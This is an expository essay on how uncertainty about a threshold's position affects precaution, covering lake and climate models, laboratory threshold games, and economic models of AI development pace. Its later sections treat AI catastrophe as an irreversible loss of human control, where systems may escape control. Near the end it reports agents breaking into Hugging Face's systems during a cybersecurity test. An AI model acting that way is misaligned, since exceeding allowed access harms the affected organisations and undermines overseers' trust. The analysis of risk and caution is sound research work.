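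The earlier one-period example can be extended to show the effect of learning as both bounds move apart together. Each unit of activity is worth 2, crossing the threshold causes a loss of 100, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 − w and 50 + w. Suppose the planner now has many seasons ahead, and a lake that turns murky clears by the next season. She is at the safe edge, 50 − w, and considers trying 50 for one season. The trial brings in an extra 2w, with a one-half chance of losing 100. If the lake stays clear, she can remain at 50 and earn the extra 2w every season. If it turns murky, she returns to the safe edge.

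| Half-width w | Expected cost of the trial season | Expected gain in each later season | Later seasons needed to repay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 15 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 |

None of these trials is worth making for one season's benefits alone. With four later seasons, though, the planner should make the trial at w = 10 but not at w = 5. Without learning, she kept to the safe edge until w reached 20. Learning can therefore make risk worthwhile at a narrower spread, and the case for a trial gets stronger as the spread widens. This fits Rogers's finding that the value of information generally justifies a greater risk of crossing the threshold.

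The trial costs little because the lake recovers quickly. If the water stayed murky for five seasons, at a cost of 100 per season, the planner at w = 20 would need eleven later seasons, rather than one, to recover the expected cost.

### Adding a tipping risk to a climate model

Climate economists often measure precaution by the social cost of carbon, which is the economic loss from emitting one more ton. A higher figure justifies a higher carbon price and deeper emissions cuts. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) calculates it with a model called DSICE. DSICE extends DICE, economist William Nordhaus's standard model of the climate and the economy, by adding random economic growth, a stronger aversion to risk, and a tipping event such as the melting of an ice sheet. Temperature affects the probability of the event, but later cooling cannot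 undo it.

In their benchmark case, economic risk alone gives a social cost of 61 dollars per ton of carbon for 2005, 65 percent more than without the random growth. Adding the tipping risk raises this to 125 dollars (about 34 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide), and other plausible assumptions about tipping raise it to 354 dollars (about 97 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide). Cai and colleagues stress that the tipping events behind these figures are bad but not catastrophic.

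The calculations give a good idea of how much a tipping risk can matter under realistic conditions. But they compare a climate that may tip with one that can't, or a more dangerous tipping process with a milder one. Such changes can raise both the chance of catastrophe and the benefit of avoiding a little more warming. The calculations don't show whether the carbon price would rise or fall if the possible thresholds were spread more widely around the same mean.

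Cai and colleagues find that the social cost of carbon increases in proportion to the variance of beliefs about the damage from tipping. Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes a risk-averse planner more cautious. She would rather lose 10 percent of her income for certain than face equal chances of losing nothing and losing 20 percent. If well-being is measured by the logarithm of income, as is common, the expected loss of well-being is about 6 percent larger with the gamble. Greater uncertainty about the damage therefore increases the expected loss of well-being from crossing the threshold, wherever it lies, whereas greater uncertainty about the threshold's position may make the next step less likely to cross it. A model that increases both uncertainties at once would mix two effects that can work in opposite directions.

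Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's 2014 climate model is closer to the lake problem, because its policymaker learns about a temperature threshold as the world warms. With a fixed threshold and no delay, all the risk comes from new warming, whereas in DSICE the risk continues while the world stays warm. Cai and colleagues point out that Lemoine and Traeger assume that tipping has its full impact immediately and that the size of that impact is known, which makes the threshold easier to analyse than a real ice sheet.

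Klaus Keller, Benjamin Bolker and David Bradford (2004) studied a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, a review by Cai (2020), lists their work among the climate models in which beliefs change as data arrive. Uncertainty about the threshold's location can reduce the benefit of cutting emissions now, for the same reason as in the lake, but only if the world is already close enough to the middle of the range of possible thresholds. Published estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon give a sense of how close the world is.

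### The width of a climate threshold in tons of carbon

Policymakers control temperature only through emissions, so even when a threshold's temperature is known, the emissions that would reach it are uncertain. Cai cites a 2016 estimate by MacDougall, Swart and Knutti that average warming is 1.72°C per 1,000 gigatons of carbon, with a 5–95 percent range of 0.88 to 2.52°C. (Cai's review says 100 gigatons, evidently by mistake.) Suppose an ice sheet collapses at exactly 2°C of warming. At the average response, the threshold lies at about 1,160 gigatons of total emissions. Across the 5–95 percent range, it lies between about 790 and 2,270 gigatons. In reality, the critical temperature is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

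The published range corresponds roughly to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The table gives the probability that the next 10 gigatons cross the threshold for standard deviations of 0.25°C, 0.5°C and 0.75°C.

| Standard deviation of warming per 1,000 gigatons | Starting at 700 gigatons | Starting at 1,000 gigatons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25°C | about 0% | 1.8% |
| 0.5°C | 0.3% | 1.4% |
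| 0.75°C | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Wider uncertainty makes a small cut in emissions more valuable at 700 gigatons but less valuable at 1,000 gigatons. If crossing the threshold is irreversible and the planner would already have noticed it, the relevant figure is the probability of crossing given that it hasn't happened yet. At 1,000 gigatons, that probability also falls as uncertainty widens, from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. So at a realistic level of uncertainty, a further increase could raise or lower the value of a cut, depending on how much carbon the world has already emitted.

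Widening the range of possible warming leaves the median threshold at about 1,160 gigatons, but it raises the upper end of the threshold's range more than it lowers the lower end. The example is therefore not a pure mean-preserving spread.

The range of scientific estimates rarely widens symmetrically either. Cai gives the example of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put its likely range at 2 to 4.5°C in 2007 and widened it to 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, adding only the possibility of less warming. A planner who took less precaution in response might have been reacting to that possibility and not to the greater uncertainty.

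### The choice of prior

Most numerical studies try only a few initial probability distributions, or priors. Two priors with the same mean and standard deviation can lead to very different policies. In Brozović and Schlenker's lake model, the manager's bell curve around 0.983 could be replaced with two equally likely possible thresholds, equally far from that mean. At a standard deviation of 0.1, precaution is about 0.06 under both priors. At 0.5, it is 0.18 with two thresholds and 0.08 with the bell curve. At 1.0, it is practically zero with two thresholds and 0.05 with the bell curve.

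When the two candidate thresholds are at 0.48 and 1.48, the manager can make a large difference by guarding against the nearer one. When they are at −0.02 and 1.98, the lake is either lost or safe whatever she does. A study with only two candidate thresholds can therefore exaggerate both the rise and the fall in optimal precaution as uncertainty grows, and a study limited to small standard deviations will show only the rise.

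Some researchers draw many possible values of an uncertain parameter, solve the model as if each value were known, and average the answers. This common shortcut can hide the pattern completely, and Cai warns that it can give very biased results. In the one-period example, a planner who knows the threshold goes exactly up to it, so the average answer is 50 units, or 30 units of precaution, at every half-width up to 20. A planner who has to choose without knowing the threshold takes 40 units of precaution at w = 10 and 45 at w = 15.

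Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, go further and question the use of any single distribution, arguing that managers of a lake-like system may not know the right probabilities or may be unable to agree on them. Cai mentions two rules for such cases. Under the max-min rule, the planner chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. Under the min-max regret rule, she minimises the largest possible gap between what she earns and what she would have earned had she known the threshold.

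Neither the max-min rule nor the minimax-regret rule removes the reversal in the one-period example. The safe edge guarantees a payoff of 100 − 2w, while going to the limit of 80 units guarantees at least 60, so a max-min planner goes to the limit once w exceeds 20. The largest possible regret is 4w at the safe edge and 40 + 2w at the limit, so a planner who minimises it also switches at w = 20, as does one who maximises her expected payoff. The reversal here therefore doesn't depend on the planner's ability to put probabilities on the threshold, although it does require the loss to be moderate. If crossing the threshold caused a loss of 200, none of the three planners would go to the limit at any w.

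## Laboratory experiments with groups facing an uncertain threshold

The planners discussed so far decide alone, but a lake or fishery usually has many users, and each can rely on the others to cut back. Economists study such situations in the laboratory with threshold public-goods games. Each player receives money and decides how much of it to pay into a common account. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, everyone loses money, including the players who paid most. The group's total contribution represents its level of precaution.

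A single planner who takes less precaution when she is more uncertain about the threshold does so because it raises her expected payoff. In a group, contributions can also fall because each player would rather let the others pay, which leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Average contributions alone don't show which reason applies, so it is useful to compare them with what a single planner in charge of everyone's money would contribute.

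### Ten players with poker chips

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every player in the group €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. The players first announced non-binding targets and pledges, then contributed once.

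When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. All ten reached it when the threshold was still known and only the loss was uncertain, at anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation broke down, and groups contributed an average of 77 chips. Nine groups were then certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance of escaping it.

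In their 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg added three ranges between these extremes, all with a mean of 150.

| Possible thresholds | Best total for the group | Average total contributed | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

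In the 145–155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

A planner acting for the whole group would contribute more in each successive row of the table, but the players contributed much less once the range was 20 chips wide. Their decline is therefore a failure of cooperation rather than a sensible response to uncertainty. If everyone had given all 20 chips at the widest range, each player would have finished €10 ahead, but the average player lost money.

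Cooperation failed where the theory predicted, once the range was wider than 15.8 chips. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, so she gains €0.95. The added risk of the loss costs her €1.50 on average if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.75 if it is 20 chips wide. The group gains only €0.50 from the missing chip, because all ten players give up €0.05, and it risks losing €150. The possible loss is therefore 15.8 times the gain for one player and 300 times the gain for the group.

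Trust declined along with contributions. With a known threshold, 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, but only 55 percent did so with the 140–160 range and 18 percent with the 100–200 range. The players still judged correctly where the threshold was likely to be, with an average estimate close to 150 however wide the range was.

### The chance of making the difference

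In McBride's version of the local-density rule, a player contributes if the chance that her contribution is decisive exceeds its cost divided by the project's value to her. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride 2010) tested this theory in the laboratory. Five players each chose whether to contribute to a project. In the first version of the game, the project needed three contributors. In the second, the number needed was equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and in the third, it was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. A contribution that could complete the project is therefore decisive with probability 1, 1/3 and 1/5 respectively. The table shows the largest number of contributors that self-interested players can sustain, according to the theory.

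| Value of the project to each player | Threshold 3 | Threshold 2–4 | Threshold 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times the cost | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 times the cost | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The effect of uncertainty again depends on the project's value, and in the middle row contributions rise and then fall, just as a single planner's precaution can. But a planner acting for all five players would count the project's value to each of them and want 3, 4 and then 5 contributors in every row, so the zeros in the table are all failures of cooperation. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* similarly finds in theory that, with enough uncertainty about the required total, self-interested players always provide too little.

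The experimental support is partial. In their survey of earlier experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg report that wider uncertainty tended to reduce contributions in McBride's experiment when the project had a low value, but they list no increase when it had a high value. They do report that uncertainty raised contributions in an experiment by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001) when the average threshold was low.

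### Unknown odds and early payments

Users of a real lake may not even know how likely each possible threshold is. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) gave each member of a six-player group €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

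Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. A third set knew only that it was one of these amounts. For the third set, a participant in another room, who did not know the purpose, had spread 52 balls over the possible amounts however he or she liked. A draw from those balls later determined the threshold.

Groups contributed €121 on average when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they did not know the odds either. All ten groups in the first version reached €120, compared with two of ten in the second and none in the third. The evidence that unknown odds reduce contributions further is weaker than the evidence that an unknown threshold reduces them. Totals under unknown odds ranged from €26 to €118. In a regression that accounts for groups' initial proposals and first-round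 payments, the remaining difference between the second and third versions is about €11 and not statistically significant. Players who don't know the odds may also expect a higher or lower threshold on average, so the third version does not isolate the effect of the spread of possible thresholds.

Groups that contributed more in the first round also contributed more later, with correlations of 0.72 under known odds and 0.78 under unknown odds. Their non-binding proposals predicted later contributions much less well. Under unknown odds, the group that contributed most overall started with €14, and the one that contributed least started with €6. Afterwards, 40 percent of players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early, costly commitment helps groups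 cope with uncertainty. This is plausible, but they did not assign groups to start high or low, so high first-round contributions may partly reflect how generous the members already were.

Under known odds, groups paid an average of €101, almost exactly the €100 a planner would choose. A planner would not pay for complete safety, because that would take all €240 and leave nothing to protect. But the players don't seem to have reasoned this way. They proposed an average of €124 and then paid less, so the match probably arose because cooperation partly broke down.

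### Telling the two kinds of decline apart

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 participants and added two narrower ranges. Groups given a narrower range started with 0–240 and learned of the change only before the sixth round. The table also shows Hurlstone and colleagues' calculations for a group that maximises its joint payoff and for players who each maximise their own.

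| Final range of thresholds | Best total for the group | Total if players are self-interested | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 only | $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $108–132 | $132 | $125 | $124 | 61% |
| $84–156 | $156 | $99 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240 | $107 | $11 | $101 | 42% |

The total contribution that is best for the group rises and then falls as the range of possible thresholds widens, as the single planner's precaution does in the earlier models. With these payoffs, it peaks at about $157, when the range is about $74 wide. Actual contributions peaked at a much narrower range.

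Groups contributed similar amounts in the last two rows, but their losses differed. With the range 84–156, they gave $47 less than would have been best. At the average contribution, a group could expect to keep about $55, compared with $84 if it had paid for full safety. With the range 0–240, the average contribution was close to the best one, so groups gave up almost none of their expected payoff. The loss was therefore greatest at the intermediate range, although cooperation would seem to have failed worst at the widest range if judged by contributions alone.

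The comparison is less clean because groups in the middle rows got the news only after playing five rounds under the wide range. Groups whose range narrowed to 108–132 contributed significantly more in the second half of the game than groups whose range stayed wide. The increase in their chance of avoiding the loss, from 42 to 61 percent, was not statistically significant.

### Sharing a resource year after year

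In these experiments, players pay towards a single final total. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) instead analyses a resource that players share indefinitely, such as a reservoir that refills every year unless total use passes a threshold and salt water ruins it for good.

If the players know the threshold, the threat of disaster can help them cooperate. Each player can take a share of the safe total every year, or take everything left at once and destroy the resource. If the safe total is large enough and the players are patient, nobody gains from taking everything while the others hold back. The players can then keep to the best level of use without a treaty or enforcement. But they still have to trust each other, because a player who expects the others to use up the resource does best to join in.

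Players who don't know the threshold know only that their present use is safe, and they can find out whether a higher level is safe only by trying it. Diekert shows that players who coordinate on the cautious outcome either keep their use where it is or raise it once and then stop. One large step carries the same risk as several small ones over the same distance, and it brings the extra water sooner. In a 2015 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, Diekert compares raising use to walking towards a cliff in the dark. The result holds only if the damage doesn't depend on how far the players overshoot. If a larger overshoot does more damage, they may do better to raise their use in small steps.

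An unknown threshold can therefore still restrain a group, but often too weakly. A player who takes more water keeps all of it, while everyone shares the risk. In one of Diekert's examples, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and players value next year's well-being at 80 percent of this year's. If present use is 50, a sole owner would leave it there. Ten players would raise it to 75, with a 50 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. If present use is 65, the ten players would also leave it there, because they have more to lose and less to gain.

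Diekert's formulas can be used to widen the range around a fixed mean, though he does not do this himself. Suppose the threshold lies between 50 − w and 50 + w, and present use is at the near edge of this range. A sole owner stays at the edge until w reaches about 22, but ten players stay only until it reaches about 11. Between these widths, the players take a risk that the owner would refuse, and the group is worse off as a result. Beyond 22, the owner would also accept some risk, so only the players' increase in use beyond the owner's is a failure of cooperation.

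Learning also makes the contrast between known and unknown thresholds less sharp than in one-shot games. Diekert concludes that players still use more of the resource when uncertainty is greater, but partly because they have more to gain from trying a higher level of use.

### The planner who decides alone

Neither these experiments nor the twelve earlier ones in Barrett and Dannenberg's survey, which used groups of 2 to 100 players, put a single person in charge of the whole decision. They therefore don't test the prediction that a single planner's precaution first rises and then falls.

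People might depart from optimal precaution even without anyone to free-ride on. In several of the earlier experiments, players drew on a shared resource of unknown size, and the less certain they were of its size, the more they tended to overestimate it. A lone manager with this bias would become less careful as her uncertainty grew, even where the best response was to take less.

A simple test could use the payoffs from Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment. One player would receive the whole group's $240 and face each of the four ranges from the start. Her best contributions would be $120, $132, $156 and $107, respectively. Experimenters could also ask her where she expected the threshold to be, as Barrett and Dannenberg asked their players, to help distinguish a mistaken estimate from a deliberate decision to take less precaution.

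## Economic models of how fast to develop AI when the danger level is unknown

A company that trains ever more capable AI systems faces a choice much like the aquifer planner's, because each step brings a gain but may cause an irreversible loss. Most economists who model this choice describe the danger by an arrival rate, so their models have no threshold whose position could be uncertain. The uncertainty is instead about matters such as how well safety research works, whether the technology is harmful at all, or who will win a race.

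### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who must set rules for an AI developer without knowing how productive safety research is. Capability F runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its arrival rate is

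[h(F) + k(F) × speed of development] · e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger per month of use, which Gan calls state hazard. A system in operation has a new chance to escape control every month. The second term contains k(F), the danger per unit of capability gained, or step hazard. This danger comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of danger.

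A developer that works at half speed takes the same steps, so its total step hazard stays the same, but it spends twice as long at each capability level. Without new safety knowledge, its total state hazard doubles. Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the developer learns enough about safety in the extra time to offset the longer exposure.

Gan bases the model's numbers on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If independent assessors limit each company's risk, the probability falls to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. These inputs are judgments, not estimates, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks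 of only 5 to 10 percent.

In this scenario, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of the usual 50 percent, stretches development to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while a one-year pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then moves through the more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

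### Planning for the least productive safety research

Gan's regulator wants to promise that the arrival rate will never exceed 4.92 percent a month and that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard 57 times the limit, and the developer would need to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the reduction takes longer than the 30 months the developer has, and no plan can keep both promises.

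One workable plan is to do only safety research for up to a year, then follow the original development path, delayed by the same amount of time. After a year, computing power will have grown enough that the developer needs only an eighth of it to stay on that path. The developer can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

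If the regulator starts out knowing that productivity is exactly as assumed, the plan of this type that sacrifices the least begins with 7.5 months of safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of the services. If she instead thinks productivity could be anywhere between 69 and 131 percent of the assumed value, she needs the full year of research and loses 13 percent of the services. If the range widens to between 50 and 150 percent, she has to give up one of the promises. Wider uncertainty therefore requires more precaution until the guarantee becomes impossible.

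The upper half of the regulator's beliefs doesn't affect this result because she insists on a guarantee. If she averaged over the possibilities instead, uncertainty could shorten the pause. Gan does not make this calculation, but the scenario's numbers allow it. Suppose she extends an initial pause, with safety research at its usual level, for as long as each extra month lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. Suppose also that development after the pause follows its original path instead of speeding up, and that full-speed development without a pause carries a 75 percent risk whatever the productivity of safety research. If she is sure of the assumed productivity, she pauses for about 16 months. If productivity is equally likely to be zero or twice the assumed value, she pauses for about 8. At zero productivity the pause adds no safety knowledge, and at twice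 the assumed value most of the reduction in risk comes early. The calculation leaves out what she would probably learn during the pause about whether the research was working.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the regulator minimises her worst-case regret across several possible safety technologies. The danger of each capability level is again the same under all of them.

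### What rivals and agreements change

A company in a race gains customers by finishing first but bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model to three competing companies. They take 18 months to develop AI, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend development to 69 months and lower that probability to about 4 percent. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose 18 months, so the result is the gap between the two durations rather than the 18 months itself.

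Gan attributes most of this gap to competition for customers. If every company published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the joint pace. The White House accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

A rival country may also break an agreement in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country whose rival is six months behind when both pause. At first, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because computing power keeps growing. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Neither paper varies uncertainty about the danger.

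*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a threshold, but its position is known. The threshold represents the state of safety research and rises at a constant rate. Two firms face no danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster arrives at a rate that grows with the firm's distance above it. The firms race if this rate is low and hold back if it is high, and in between either outcome can persist. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems from each other for a while.

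*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the countries are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible, pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither can count on winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also includes technological uncertainty, as random changes in the value of advanced AI, but these do not affect its main result.

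### A known risk, and a harm that time may reveal

Several of these papers build on a 2024 model in which the economist Charles Jones weighs faster growth from AI against existential risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes the risks in that model as known and says that limited use of a dangerous technology may still be best. Society should keep using it as long as the extra well-being from growth exceeds the added chance of extinction times the value of everything society would lose. In a 2025 paper, Jones examines how much to spend on reducing the risk.

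In a simple extension where AI development carries a constant extinction rate of 1 percent a year, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 years of it. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the chance is 68 percent. After 50 safe years, the average estimate of the rate has also fallen from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. A planner who is unsure of the rate therefore has reason to continue for longer than one who is certain it is 1 percent, although both start with the same estimate of the yearly risk.

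Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) considers how a society should adopt a new technology while learning about its harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe this as learning by waiting, because the information comes with time. In their own model, society also learns by doing, as it uses the technology more widely. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can reverse an expansion. They find that a regulator gets the best worst-case result from a speed limit that she adjusts as evidence arrives, whatever the company privately knows.

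The only uncertainty in their model is whether the technology is good or bad, not the position of a threshold or an arrival rate. Wider uncertainty of this kind can favour waiting. Suppose full adoption is equally likely to be worth 2 + x or 2 − x, an average of 2, and a year's wait would reveal which. If a benefit next year counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now, waiting is better once x exceeds about 2.2, because society can decline the technology if it turns out to be bad. Waiting helps here because it provides information without risk. It would not reveal a fixed threshold that a developer can locate only by crossing it.

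### A random parameter and a fixed critical value

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, treats the threshold as fixed instead of uncertain, as is usual, and lets a parameter such as the computing power used in training vary at random around it. Below the threshold there is no loss, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. The model has no decision-maker, so it has no optimal pace of AI development.

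In a single period, uncertainty about the parameter has the same effect as uncertainty about the critical value, so the one-period results carry over. If the parameter follows a bell curve centred below the critical value, the benefit of slightly lowering the parameter's average first rises and then falls as the curve widens.

Perrier's theorem also equates the probability of a very large loss with the probability of a crossing. The proof does not establish this. It assumes that the loss grows without limit as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. The largest losses could then occur only in a narrow band just past that value, and the probability of landing in the band shrinks to zero as the size of the loss considered increases.

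### Two firms and an unknown threshold

The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest AI counterpart to the aquifer problem. Two firms develop AI at the same speed until they stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so disaster strikes as if the leading firm had crossed a fixed but unknown capability threshold. The disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

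A firm keeps adding capability as long as one more unit raises its profit by a larger percentage than the threshold hazard. If the unit adds 5 percent to profit, for example, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 5 percent per unit. This is the aquifer rule with a loss-to-gain ratio of 20. A more patient planner had a higher ratio in the aquifer case, but patience makes no difference here because the gain in profit is permanent, as the loss would be.

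Fudenberg and Koh show that firms stop earlier if the hazard is higher at every capability level. They do not examine how firms' stopping decisions change when beliefs about the threshold are more spread out around the same mean, and the other AI models described here do not cover it either. The figures in the table are a new calculation of this effect using their rule, not a result from their paper.

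In this example, capability is measured in months of development, and beliefs about the threshold follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 months. Each further month raises profits by 5 percent if both firms advance together. A firm that advances alone also takes customers from its rival, which initially adds another 5 percent. Firms that agree to stop together therefore continue until the hazard reaches 5 percent a month. Competing firms may continue until it reaches 10 percent, but no further, provided each sees immediately when the other stops. Without a threshold, firms would never stop, so the table measures precaution by how early they stop.

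| Standard deviation of beliefs (months) | Stop by agreement (month) | Chance of disaster | Latest stop under competition (month) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 26.1 | 6% | 27.2 | 13% |
| 5 | 24.5 | 13% | 27.4 | 30% |
| 7.5 | 24.1 | 22% | 29.4 | 47% |
| 10 | 24.8 | 30% | 33.0 | 62% |

As uncertainty grows, precaution rises and then falls in both cases, peaking at a standard deviation of about 7 months under the agreement and about 3.5 under competition. The prospect of taking customers doubles the gain from another month, which halves the loss-to-gain ratio, so precaution starts to fall at half the standard deviation. Between these two values, more uncertainty makes cooperating firms stop earlier but can lead competing firms to go further.

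Competition can do more damage when firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms learn slowly enough, both may continue until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops alone falls behind while the danger remains.

The table counts only the firms' own profits as the loss. If the agreement also covered harm to everyone else, and the total loss were five times as large, the firms would stop at about 13 months when the standard deviation was 10 months. Their precaution would keep rising as uncertainty grew, until the standard deviation reached about 35 months, which is more than the expected distance to the threshold.

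## Whether wider uncertainty about dangerous AI capability levels argues for less caution

Once the AI firms in the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's rule are unsure enough about the threshold, further uncertainty leads them to stop later. Someone could use the same reasoning to argue against slowing real AI development. Suppose a developer thinks the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 200 units of capability, and each unit brings benefits equal to 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. Holding back by one unit lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. On average, this avoids 0.5 percent of that loss but gives up benefits equal to 1 percent of it. If the developer's range were only 50 units, holding back by one unit would avoid 2 percent of the loss on average and be worthwhile.

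The arithmetic is correct, and the benefits may be far more certain than the danger. She can repeat the calculation at each step until the possible positions of the threshold span only the next 100 units. By then she has taken a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. So each step can be a good bet even when taking all of them is very dangerous.

### A complaint about the numbers themselves

People sometimes confuse this argument with the one in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which they regard as speculation in the form of numbers. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time concrete evidence exists, but argue that governments have to set priorities, and point out that governments don't spend much effort on the risk of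 an alien invasion.

The published estimates give them some support. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from about 10 to 99.99 percent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

But if these estimates are worthless, the case for less caution is unsupported too, because it relies on an estimate that the next unit of capability is unlikely to cross the threshold.

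Even if the headline figures were accurate, they would be of limited use, because they give the total chance of catastrophe, while the value of one step back depends on how that chance is distributed. A 20 percent risk spread evenly over the next 10 units of capability is 2 percent per unit, while the same risk spread over 100 units is 0.2 percent. If the benefit of each unit equals 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe, the developer should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

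Analysts can work without probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends additional tools for handling uncertainty. These tools don't automatically favour caution. In the one-period example, planners who used the max-min or min-max regret rule gave up caution at the same width of uncertainty as a planner who used probabilities.

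### How close the developers think they are

The effect of wider uncertainty depends first on how far away the dangerous level is. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

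So in August, OpenAI was close to this threshold or already past it. It resembled Pannell's manager at 0.49, for whom any additional uncertainty lowers the local density. Judged only by distance from the threshold, cybersecurity fits the argument for less caution well.

However, reaching the Critical level did not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Models can also do harm before they reach that level. Earlier that summer, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. A developer's capability threshold is therefore a warning line, and the level at which a catastrophe would happen could be above or below it. That level also depends on safeguards and on how well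 potential victims defend themselves.

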